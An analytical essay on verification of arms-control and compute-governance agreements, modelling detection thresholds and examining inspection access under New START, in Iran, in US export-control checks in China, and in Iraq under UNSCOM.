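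Suppose that cheating on a compute treaty is worth 3 to a state if nobody detects it. If other states do detect it, the cheat gains nothing, and with probability q they impose a punishment that costs it 6. Let d be the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay when

3(1 − d) ≤ 6qd, or d ≥ 3/(3 + 6q)

If punishment is certain, inspectors and other observers must detect a third of violations. If punishment follows half the time, they must detect half, and if a quarter of the time, two-thirds. A regulator with weak enforcement therefore needs more access.

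How much access an inspecting state gets depends on how much the host trusts it to show restraint. Suppose a host will permit inspections that detect 60% of violations when the two states have working relations, 40% when relations are strained and 20% when they are hostile. With inspections alone, only three of the nine combinations of relations and enforcement allow a deal.

When satellites and other outside observation supplement inspections, a violation escapes only if both miss it. If outside observation detects 25% of violations on its own, and its failures are unrelated to the inspectors', then a treaty that needs a detection rate of 0.50 can tolerate inspectors missing two-thirds of violations, because the chance that both miss one is 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.50. Inspections therefore need a detection rate of only 0.33, which is below the 0.4 that a state in strained relations will permit.

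| Chance that punishment follows detection | Detection needed | Needed from inspections, with outside observation | Working relations (0.6) | Strained relations (0.4) | Hostile relations (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Deal | Deal | Only with outside observation |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Deal | Only with outside observation | No deal |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.56 | Only with outside observation | No deal | No deal |

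Outside observation doubles the number of combinations that allow a deal. One of the added deals is between hostile states and is possible only because punishment is certain. Outside observation that detects 25% of violations is never enough by itself to allow a closed deal, which would require it to detect at least a third.

The benefit of adding satellites depends on satellites and inspectors having different blind spots. A state might hide chips in a small building that satellites overlook. Inspectors who chose their sites from satellite pictures would overlook it too, so the satellites would add almost nothing.

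False alarms also make deals harder. Coe and Vaynman leave them out of their model, though they note that frequent ones would undermine a deal by punishing states that comply. In this example, suppose that punishment is certain and that other states wrongly conclude that a complying state has cheated one time in five. A state that obeys the treaty then expects to lose 1.2, and the chance of detection needed to make cheating worse than obeying rises from 0.33 to 0.47. States with strained relations could then no longer reach a deal based on inspections alone. Since permitted and forbidden training use the same chips, false alarms could be a bigger problem for a compute regulator than for the inspectors who counted missiles.

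The example also treats relations between states and enforcement as separate, but they may be linked. Hostile states may be quicker to punish each other, so hostility and certain punishment could occur together more often than it seems. Friendly states might agree to generous inspections and then hesitate to punish the violations inspectors find.

### Real secrets and excuses

This view is hard to test mainly because nobody outside a government knows how much an inspection would expose. If the only sign of a severe trade-off is that a state refused inspectors, the theory can only explain refusals after they happen. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by relying on what officials wrote and said in private. But they chose their cases, and although those arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, the trade-off did not necessarily cause that much of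 it. Some of their clearest predictions remain untested, such as the prediction that two rival open societies should find it easier to agree than two rival closed ones.

Private statements can mislead too, because officials have reasons to exaggerate danger when advising their own leaders. Before the INF Treaty, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals objected to inspectors more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Inspections would embarrass the armed forces but do little to change the military balance. The British Admiralty's account of its empty stores also deserves a little suspicion, since a navy that wanted more money had reason to describe its stocks as dangerously low.

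Offers of inspection can also be insincere. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. In 1984, American officials disagreed over whether to propose such inspections in the chemical weapons talks. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded inspection of all military and government sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the country should not propose inspections it could not accept itself.

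The inspecting side can make a similar excuse. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was physically possible, as Daley explains, but depended on favourable assumptions about geology and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a compute treaty could likewise demand that inspectors be able to catch every conceivable hidden cluster, knowing that no host would allow the access this required.

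Mistaking real fear for an excuse can do at least as much harm as the opposite mistake. Before 2003, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Saddam Hussein had reason to fear what the inspectors might reveal about his security.

Governments could measure what inspections would expose before deciding whether to accept them. A government could have its own staff inspect one of its data centres under the proposed rules, then ask its intelligence services what foreign inspectors could have learned. It would keep the answer secret, so rivals could not use it to judge whether a refusal was justified. But its leaders would find out whether officials who had warned them against inspections were protecting the country or their own interests.

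## Whether inspections survive a breakdown in relations

A government might shut inspectors out because relations have collapsed, because it fears an attack, because it wants something in return for access, or because it has something to hide. These refusals look much alike from outside, but the circumstances can differ, such as what had just happened and which sites the government left open. In two well-documented breakdowns, New START and the IAEA's inspections in Iran, the inspecting side maintained that the duty to admit inspectors still applied after the visits had ended.

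### How New START lost its inspectors

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the initial halt was not political. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission last met in October 2021, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023).

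After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off separate talks on nuclear stability, but the two governments kept discussing how to restart inspections safely. On 8 August, after the United States gave notice of a visit, Russia barred inspectors from all its sites under New START. Bugos (2022), in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*, reports that the Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of creating "unilateral advantages" for itself. The ministry argued that American inspectors could reach Russia, while Russian inspectors had trouble getting visas and permission to fly through US and allied airspace.

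A State Department spokesperson denied this, saying that sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections (Bugos, 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The Biden administration later said that Russia's inspectors had visas, that its inspection planes had usable routes, and that the inspectors could also take commercial flights.

The two sides arranged for the commission to discuss the dispute in Cairo in late November 2022. Russia called off the meeting a day beforehand, citing a decision "at the political level", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The treaty's protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date. Russia first called the cancellation a postponement, then refused to set a new date because of American words and actions over Ukraine. If visas had been the main obstacle, Russia would have had good reason to attend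 and raise the issue.

Much of the treaty was still working at this stage. The two sides had exchanged data on their forces in March 2022, and by 18 August they had sent 24,296 notifications about the status and location of their weapons since the treaty began. Russia warned the United States before testing its new Sarmat missile in April 2022, two months into the war.

Putin announced the suspension of the treaty on 21 February 2023, and Russia stopped sending notifications a week later. The United States withdrew from the half-yearly data exchanges in March. On 1 June it stopped its own daily notifications and closed its sites to Russian inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The United States also withheld telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit during test flights. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in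 response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023) adds that Washington revoked visas. Neither government now had any access, though the American measures were reversible.

The limits on weapons lasted longer. Russia said it would respect them and would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required. The United States did the same, and also gave notice of major exercises. In early 2024 the State Department still saw no strategic imbalance that endangered American security. But satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. The Deep Cuts Commission expected each side to lose confidence over time that the other was keeping to the warhead limit, because checking that limit depended most on visits.

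### What replaced New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. The offer concerned numbers of weapons and would not have brought inspectors back. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no negotiations followed. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump turned the offer down, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and saying it was "being grossly violated" (DW, 2026). The State Department had formally found Russia in violation over the inspections and the cancelled meeting, so Russia's refusal to admit inspectors probably made it easier for Washington to abandon the limits as well.

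Russia's foreign ministry had said that neither party was bound by the treaty any longer. Within a week, the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither Lavrov's statement nor the reported deal gives either side a way to look inside the other's missiles.

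The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The full statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also describes "the principle of state consent" as paramount. The presidents were objecting to the International Criminal Court, but inspectors also depend on states' consent.

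### Access in Iran since 2015

Iran had agreed to three sets of checks. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to report its nuclear material and let the IAEA verify the reports at declared sites. The Additional Protocol, which Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified, lets inspectors visit other places. The 2015 nuclear deal added monitoring of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

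The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, gives the fullest account of what happened to this access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) extends the account to June, and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) extends it to November. The strikes of June 2025 did not damage 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. The agency assesses that the strikes affected eight others, and Iran says the attackers also hit the remaining one, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

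| Date | Event | Access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | The 2015 deal takes effect | Declared sites, other locations under the Additional Protocol, and centrifuge workshops |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | No immediate change |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol | Inspectors lose the workshops and undeclared locations but keep visiting declared sites |
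| November 2024 | The agency's head visits Fordow and Natanz | Both enrichment plants still under regular inspection |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombs nuclear sites | The agency stops work and withdraws its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation | None |
| Late August 2025 | Inspectors return | Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency sign the Cairo agreement | By mid-November, 7 of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the others |
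| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement | Visits to undamaged facilities continue, reaching 12 of the 13 by late February |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The agency stops work |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors return | Bushehr only |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Inspectors return again | Bushehr only |
| November 2026 | Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed under threat | Bushehr only |

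The thirteenth undamaged facility was a power plant in early construction and held no nuclear material. Before the 2026 war began, Iran had therefore admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material.

Ending the Cairo agreement made less difference than the announcement suggested, because Iran was already keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites and still let them into undamaged ones under the older safeguards agreement. On 14 and 15 February 2026, two weeks before the new attacks, inspectors visited a waste store at Karaj and a small site in Tehran.

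### What the agency can no longer verify

The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the first strikes began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the highly enriched uranium and inferred the rest from the plants' operating records. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

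Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have not seen it since June 2025, and the agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors build this up from repeated measurements, seals and records, which show that the material is the same material they counted last time. A later visit can establish how much uranium is there on that day. If some is missing, the inspectors will have to work out whether bombs buried it or somebody removed it.

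The agency could verify less in its June 2026 report than in its February one. In February it could not establish the size of the stockpile at the bombed facilities, and by June it could not do so anywhere in Iran. In February it could still confirm that two facilities in Tehran had not been reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) in late December, but by June it could not confirm this for any site. It also did not know whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or working on heavy water, which some reactors need, or how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had been shut out of the workshops since 2021.

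Satellites have filled only a little of the gap. Commercial images regularly showed vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the agency could not tell from them what the vehicles were doing. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, though diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

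Losing inspection visits therefore did more damage in Iran than under New START. The United States could still count Russian silos and bombers by satellite, and a small amount of cheating on warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two such large arsenals. In Iran the main concern is a few hundred kilograms of nuclear material, which would fit in a lorry. A compute regulator that lost its inspectors might be somewhere between the two, still able to see the data centres but not to follow chips moved out of them.

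### Whether a state can suspend the duty

Iran argued in a letter of 2 February 2026 that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that inspections would conflict with its essential security. It said further cooperation would become possible if the threats ended. Iran repeated the argument in November, citing "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by Trump against its nuclear facilities. It also said it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations once conditions allowed.

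The agency replied to the February letter within a day. It said that Article 3 of the safeguards agreement requires Iran to cooperate, and that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". Grossi has also said repeatedly that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. He offered to discuss procedures that would take Iran's security concerns into account, as the Cairo agreement had tried to do.

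Iran has the weaker legal argument. A state cannot ordinarily use its own legislation to excuse a failure to carry out a treaty, so Iran's law of July 2025 does not help it. Iran could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, which would also end its safeguards agreement, but it has chosen to stay. It claims the standing of a member while delaying a member's main duty until another government changes its behaviour.

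But the agency's position is less absolute in practice than it sounds. It stopped work itself both times the bombing started, and in June 2025 it withdrew its staff for their safety. It has called the situation unprecedented. Grossi also reminded the Board that earlier resolutions by the agency's members held that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the United Nations Charter. The dispute is mainly about how long an attack excuses a state from admitting inspectors, and whether the threat of another attack also excuses it. The safeguards agreement was not written with such a case in mind, since its drafters had little reason to expect that governments that relied on inspections would bomb the inspected sites.

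Russia's foreign ministry instead accused the United States of a material breach, which the Vienna Convention does recognise as a ground for suspension. It said the United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear use in ways that Russia could not confirm. The United States replied that it had exhibited them and that Russia was free to examine them. According to Bugos, New START had no provision for suspension. Russia also stopped sending notifications a week after Putin's speech, although the convention normally requires three months' notice of a suspension.

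The State Department called Russia's suspension "legally invalid" in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) and concluded that Russia was still bound by the treaty. On the same day, it announced that the United States would withhold much of what it owed Russia under the treaty, as a lawful countermeasure. The result was fewer inspections, even if Washington was right about the law.

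### Which explanation fits Russia

Russia and the United States were on bad terms for years before inspections stopped. Inspections continued after Russia took Crimea in 2014. Even after the full invasion of Ukraine, the two countries kept exchanging data and notifications and holding talks about inspections for months. Judging only by how bad relations were in March 2022, one would have expected the treaty to fail sooner, and all at once.

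Russia also claimed to fear attack. The Kremlin called American requests for inspections "insane" and "openly cynical", because Ukraine had tried to strike the same bases with what Moscow said was American help. This may explain why Russia did not relent in 2023, but it does not explain the original refusal, because Russia had barred the inspectors four months before Ukraine first struck its strategic bomber bases in December 2022.

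There is little sign that Russia was hiding a breach of the limits. For more than six months after barring visits, it kept sending notifications about individual weapons. If it had begun to cheat, it would have had to falsify these, and American satellites might have revealed a mistake. Nobody has checked the warheads on Russia's missiles since March 2020, so the evidence against concealment is weaker for warheads than for missiles and bombers.

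Bargaining is a better explanation, because both sides treated inspections as something to trade. In September 2022 Washington said it would not negotiate a successor to New START until inspections resumed, which showed Moscow how much it wanted them. In January 2023, on the eve of the State Department's deadline for reporting to Congress on the treaty, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that New START "may well fall victim" to American support for Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*. Russia then stopped carrying out the parts of the treaty that Washington said it valued, but kept to the limits, which also restrained American forces.

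This is compatible with Baklitskiy's judgement that the suspension was political. The war gave Russia both a grievance and something to ask for, and Russian officials do not separate the two in their public statements. The sequence of events fairly firmly rules out the official complaint about visas as the main cause.

### Which explanation fits Iran

Hostility with Washington explains even less of the timing in Iran. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, yet Iran applied the Additional Protocol for almost three more years and its main enrichment plants stayed open to inspectors for seven years. At least at first, Iran's dealings with the IAEA were separate from its dealings with Washington. This separation is one advantage of an international inspectorate.

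The loss of wider access in February 2021 looks like bargaining. Iran's parliament had passed a law the previous December ordering the government to restrict access unless Iran got relief from sanctions. In September 2021, Western governments dropped plans for a resolution against Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November 2025 in response to diplomatic pressure, on the day the Board passed its resolution. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had already called the agreement cancelled a month earlier, as JNS' *IAEA* reports, and no new attack had taken place in between.

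Fear of attack is a much better explanation for what happened in June 2025. Inspectors had regular access to Fordow and Natanz until the bombing, including while Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Iran told the agency about the new Isfahan plant on 12 June and agreed to an immediate inspection, which the agency planned for 13 June. Israel attacked that morning. Nothing in the record shows that the declaration led to the attack, but an Iranian official could easily conclude that it is dangerous to tell inspectors where nuclear facilities are.

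Iran's handling of Bushehr suggests that the danger it has in mind is inspections revealing useful information to an attacker. Iran reported attacks on the site on four dates in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors were back on 1 June, so Iran was evidently willing to receive them at a place that had recently come under fire. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from an inspection there, because the plant's location is no secret and its running reactor uses Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, but could learn a great deal from an account of where the 60% uranium is now.

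Iran's other complaint in November was also about whether it could trust others to show restraint. The United States had offered a reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran asked the agency to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what it learned. Inspectors know and record much of the information the reward was meant to buy, so Iran had to trust them not to sell it.

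A government hiding uranium for a future bomb would also open Bushehr to inspectors and close the other sites. The agency offered to begin with the Isfahan plant's design information, and to examine it in an office in Tehran if Iran preferred. Iran did not take up the offer, but the design information would include the plant's location, which makes its decision less suspicious. Iran has also not given the agency a report on the uranium at the bombed sites, and a truthful report would likewise reveal where the uranium is.

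Some of the evidence points to concealment. Iran shut the agency out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021, four years before the strikes, and for years it failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. It also stopped applying a rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. The older version of the rule requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives, which leaves much more time to build in secret. Iran may have wanted to keep its options open for bargaining in 2021, then found after the strikes that its uncounted uranium was its strongest remaining leverage.

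Iran closed its undamaged sites to inspectors after February 2026, which suggests that concealment was not its only motive. Before the second war, it was letting inspectors into research reactors and laboratories in Tehran. By June it had stopped, although it had no obvious new reason to hide them. War disrupts ordinary government business, and Iran may also have decided to withhold access to everything except Bushehr so that it would have more to offer later.

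By November 2026 the conflict had become what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls "a frozen war of rival blockades". Murphy reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the Board that month that no technical reason kept inspectors from the bombed sites. If so, Iran's case for keeping them out now depends only on the threat of attack. The best test would be to remove that threat credibly and see whether Iran let inspectors in. If it still refused, or asked for money first, fear would be a much less convincing explanation. In the meantime, the agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures". Iran's response to specific offers of this kind would also be informative, particularly an offer to let inspectors weigh the uranium without Iran having to disclose where it is normally kept.

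### The order in which access is lost

In both cases, inspectors lost their most intrusive access first. American and Russian inspection visits stopped in 2020, but the two governments kept exchanging data until 2023. Iran withdrew access to undeclared places and workshops in 2021 but left declared sites open until 2025. A state can end the most intrusive checks and still claim, with some justification, to be honouring the core of its agreement.

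Visits do not always end before reports do. At Iran's bombed sites both stopped together, because a report would have revealed as much as a visit. How long a check lasts seems to depend on what it would reveal to an enemy and on whether both sides gain from it. Launch notifications outlasted every other exchange between Washington and Moscow. They reveal little that radar would not show a few minutes later, and they reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack. They were also covered by a separate agreement, so Russia could suspend New START without affecting them. Negotiators of a compute treaty could likewise put warnings about dangerous AI incidents in a separate agreement, where a dispute about inspectors would be less likely to end them.

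The cases also suggest that interrupting inspections is dangerous in itself. Neither Russia in August 2022 nor Iran in July 2025 had to expel inspectors, because none had visited Russia for more than two years and the agency had already withdrawn its own from Iran. Each government only had to refuse to restart inspections that had stopped for a good reason, which is easier to defend at home and abroad than expelling inspectors. A treaty could require inspections to resume by a fixed date after any pause, unless both sides agreed to extend it. A hostile government could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly and on a known day. The United States and Russia had no such date, and they spent about a year discussing how to resume visits without finishing before the war began.

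## Whether pressure can obtain inspections without trust

On 7 October 2022, the United States published broad restrictions on chip sales to China and threatened to cut off Chinese companies that its export-control officials could not visit. The restrictions worsened already bad relations, but China soon began to allow visits it had held up for two years. Iraq came under much heavier pressure between 1991 and 2003, including a trade embargo, air strikes and finally the threat of invasion. It admitted weapons inspectors for most of that time, but it often obstructed them and kept them out entirely for almost four years.

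### What American officials check in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of American products with both civilian and military uses. It makes end-use checks, in which export-control officials visit to confirm who has a controlled product and what they use it for. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure. Analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers. An export control officer then visits the buyer, either before the product ships, to establish that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards, to check that the product is where it should be.

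The bureau rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unverified rating can mean that the officer found nobody at the address, that the buyer could not show the officer the goods, or that the buyer's government never allowed the visit.

Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, American officials request each visit through China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges it. The ministry can therefore block a check without refusing it, by not agreeing on a date. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of the bureau, said the ministry routinely constrained checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings*.

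By 2022 the visits had stopped. Kevin Kurland, a senior export enforcement official, wrote in testimony to the US Senate that China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*). China's pandemic lockdowns covered much of that period.

### The two-step rule

Under the policy of October 2022, a host government has 60 days to allow a check on a company after the bureau requests one. If it does not, the bureau can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then lose the use of licence exemptions for that company, must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence, and must file an electronic record of every shipment of physical goods. These rules inconvenience the company but do not stop it from buying.

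If the host government does nothing for another 60 days, the bureau starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled American goods to companies on that list, and officials often review applications with a presumption of refusal. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on each addition by majority vote.

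A company could therefore start to lose its American suppliers after about four months because its own government had not answered a request for a check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) widened the grounds for listing to cover companies "at significant risk" of acting against American interests, and explained that the risk could come from the host government "rather than the actions of the entities themselves". This is hard on an honest company, but it probably explains why the threat worked, because a company that cannot schedule a check can still complain to the ministry that does.

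The bureau put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day, including the chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities. On 6 December, 60 days later, the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, described a "change in attitude" at the Ministry of Commerce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*. Ten days later, the bureau took 26 Chinese parties off the list because they had passed their checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). Kurland counted more than 130 completed checks in China in the policy's first year.

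### Whether the threat caused the change

Most of the officials who credit the policy are the ones who made it. Matthew Axelrod, who announced it, told Congress in 2023 that it explained the surge in checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). But The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that in September 2024 he said cooperation had improved since China's lockdowns ended.

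The timing suggests that the threat prompted the visits. China dropped most of its lockdown rules on 7 December 2022, the day after Estevez described the ministry's new attitude and only nine days before the first 26 removals. Reopening came too late to explain how the visits began, though it may well explain part of the increase in 2023.

The threat may not have been the only cause. The October rule also removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because the bureau had verified that they were legitimate. The rule does not explain how. If officers had visited them, China had already begun to allow checks before the new policy took effect, and Kurland's account of two years without a check is too simple. The bureau's August 2023 release mentions only "lengthy scheduling delays" before the policy.

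The increase in the number of approved checks is clearer. The bureau approved 84 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in each of the fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and 62 in 2022. It approved 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the new policy, and 174 in 2024. These figures come from the inspector general and include some checks that never took place.

The same policy failed to get the checks done in Russia. By January 2024 the bureau had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already cut off most advanced exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian companies had little American trade left to protect.

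### Access during the trade disputes

Estevez warned in 2022 that Chinese attitudes had improved before and that the policy's success would depend on how long the change lasted. The trade disputes of 2025 tested whether it would last. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) recounts how the two governments rapidly escalated restrictions on each other's trade and technology, then negotiated a truce.

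Access seems to have survived, but the evidence is thin. In September 2025 the bureau added 32 organisations to the Entity List, 23 of them in China, and gave evasion of end-use checks as one of its reasons, according to Export Compliance Daily. When members of a House subcommittee asked about delays in China in February 2026, David Peters, the head of export enforcement, said he had "not yet seen evidence" that anyone was blocking requests for extended periods, New Kerala reported. That does not establish that checks were going ahead as usual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives a worldwide total of 1,840 checks in 73 countries, up from just over 1,100 in calendar year 2022, but no separate figure for China. An August 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List, according to Akin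 Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), so better figures may exist that are not public.

The threat itself has weakened. In a letter released in July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the bureau had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It had made 465 additions in 2023. Mayer Brown's *Trump's China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had put off listing more than 100 Chinese companies. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but the gap in listings fits Just Security's account that Washington held back new controls for fear of upsetting the truce.

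If fear of the Entity List opened Chinese companies to visits, the ministry should arrange them more slowly once it concludes that Washington will not list anyone. Peters spoke only four months after the last listing, which may have been too early to tell. Figures for checks in China during 2026 would be the best available test of whether the threat still matters.

### What a check can establish

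The bureau has few people to make these visits. It had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, many covering several countries, according to a proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. If there were 11 of them all year, each made nearly 150 checks on average, or about three a week. In July 2026 the bureau's current head, Jeffrey Kessler, called the enforcement unit "overburdened" and asked for money to hire more than 300 enforcement officers, according to Legis1.

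In fiscal 2023, the busiest year the auditors looked at, the bureau selected about one in every 8,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check. The bureau picks the shipments that worry it most, and many exports are harmless, so this low rate is less alarming than it sounds. But the bureau did not always use the access it had. Of the 642 checks it approved over five years, the auditors found 99 still open in its records. Nobody had carried out 23 of these. The other 76 included 13 with unsatisfactory results that should have put Chinese parties on an internal watch list, but the bureau acted on those only after the audit. Until then, the buyers had been checked without facing any consequence, which is the problem Iklé raised in 1961.

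A completed check also proves less than a treaty inspection would. An officer who visits one buyer for half a day, on a date the host government chose, can confirm that a machine is in the right building but cannot easily tell what it did last month. Nikakhtar doubted that American officials could be sure nobody had doctored the records. A buyer of AI chips could show an officer every chip on the invoice and rent their computing power to a forbidden customer the next day. End-use checks are therefore better evidence that pressure can secure access than that it can reveal violations.

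The threat also works only while the buyer wants American goods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that American sales of the Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, do not appear to have changed China's push to build its own chips. The operator of a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips would have much less to lose from the Entity List. Few other governments could make the threat. Kurland (2024) told the Senate that no other country had such an extensive set of powers to enforce export controls.

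### The inspectors' task in Iraq

The ceasefire that followed the 1991 Gulf War depended on Iraq's disarmament. Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council passed on 3 April, forbade Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, or facilities to make any of them. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would verify that Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear one.

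Iraq was under severe pressure to meet these demands. A breach would end the ceasefire and could restart the war. The Council had also imposed a full trade embargo in August 1990 on Iraq, which imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the Council could lift the sanctions once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed, but the United States and Britain could each veto that decision.

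*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the case, draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. Saddam first ordered scientists to restart work on centrifuges. He soon changed his mind under the threat of renewed war and had his chemical and biological weapons destroyed. But he did this in secret and had most of the records destroyed too, hoping inspectors would find nothing and leave quickly. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew.

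The inspectors knew more than Iraq expected, and by mid-1991 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq's declaration was incomplete. In September, Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a site with documents about nuclear weapons work. When inspectors produced evidence, Iraq admitted that it had planned a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and had researched nuclear weapons at Al-Atheer. It let the inspectors destroy eight buildings at Al-Atheer rather than explain what they had been for. At its centrifuge laboratory in Rashdiya, workers stripped the building to its frame, took away the topsoil and put up a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

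The biggest disclosures followed Kamil's defection to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials did not know what he would tell the inspectors, so they packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The papers revealed a 1990 crash programme to build a nuclear bomb, and biological weapons ready for use in missiles. A CIA review in 2004 judged that Iraq had made a genuine attempt to disclose its past programmes and that major concealment ended in 1995. But at the time, the disclosures convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

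Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. Threats of attack persuaded it to resume in November, but it soon reneged, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The strikes did not get the inspectors back in. Iraq readmitted them only in November 2002, under threat of invasion, and they found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. The United States invaded in March 2003 and then found that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

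### Fear of espionage and overthrow

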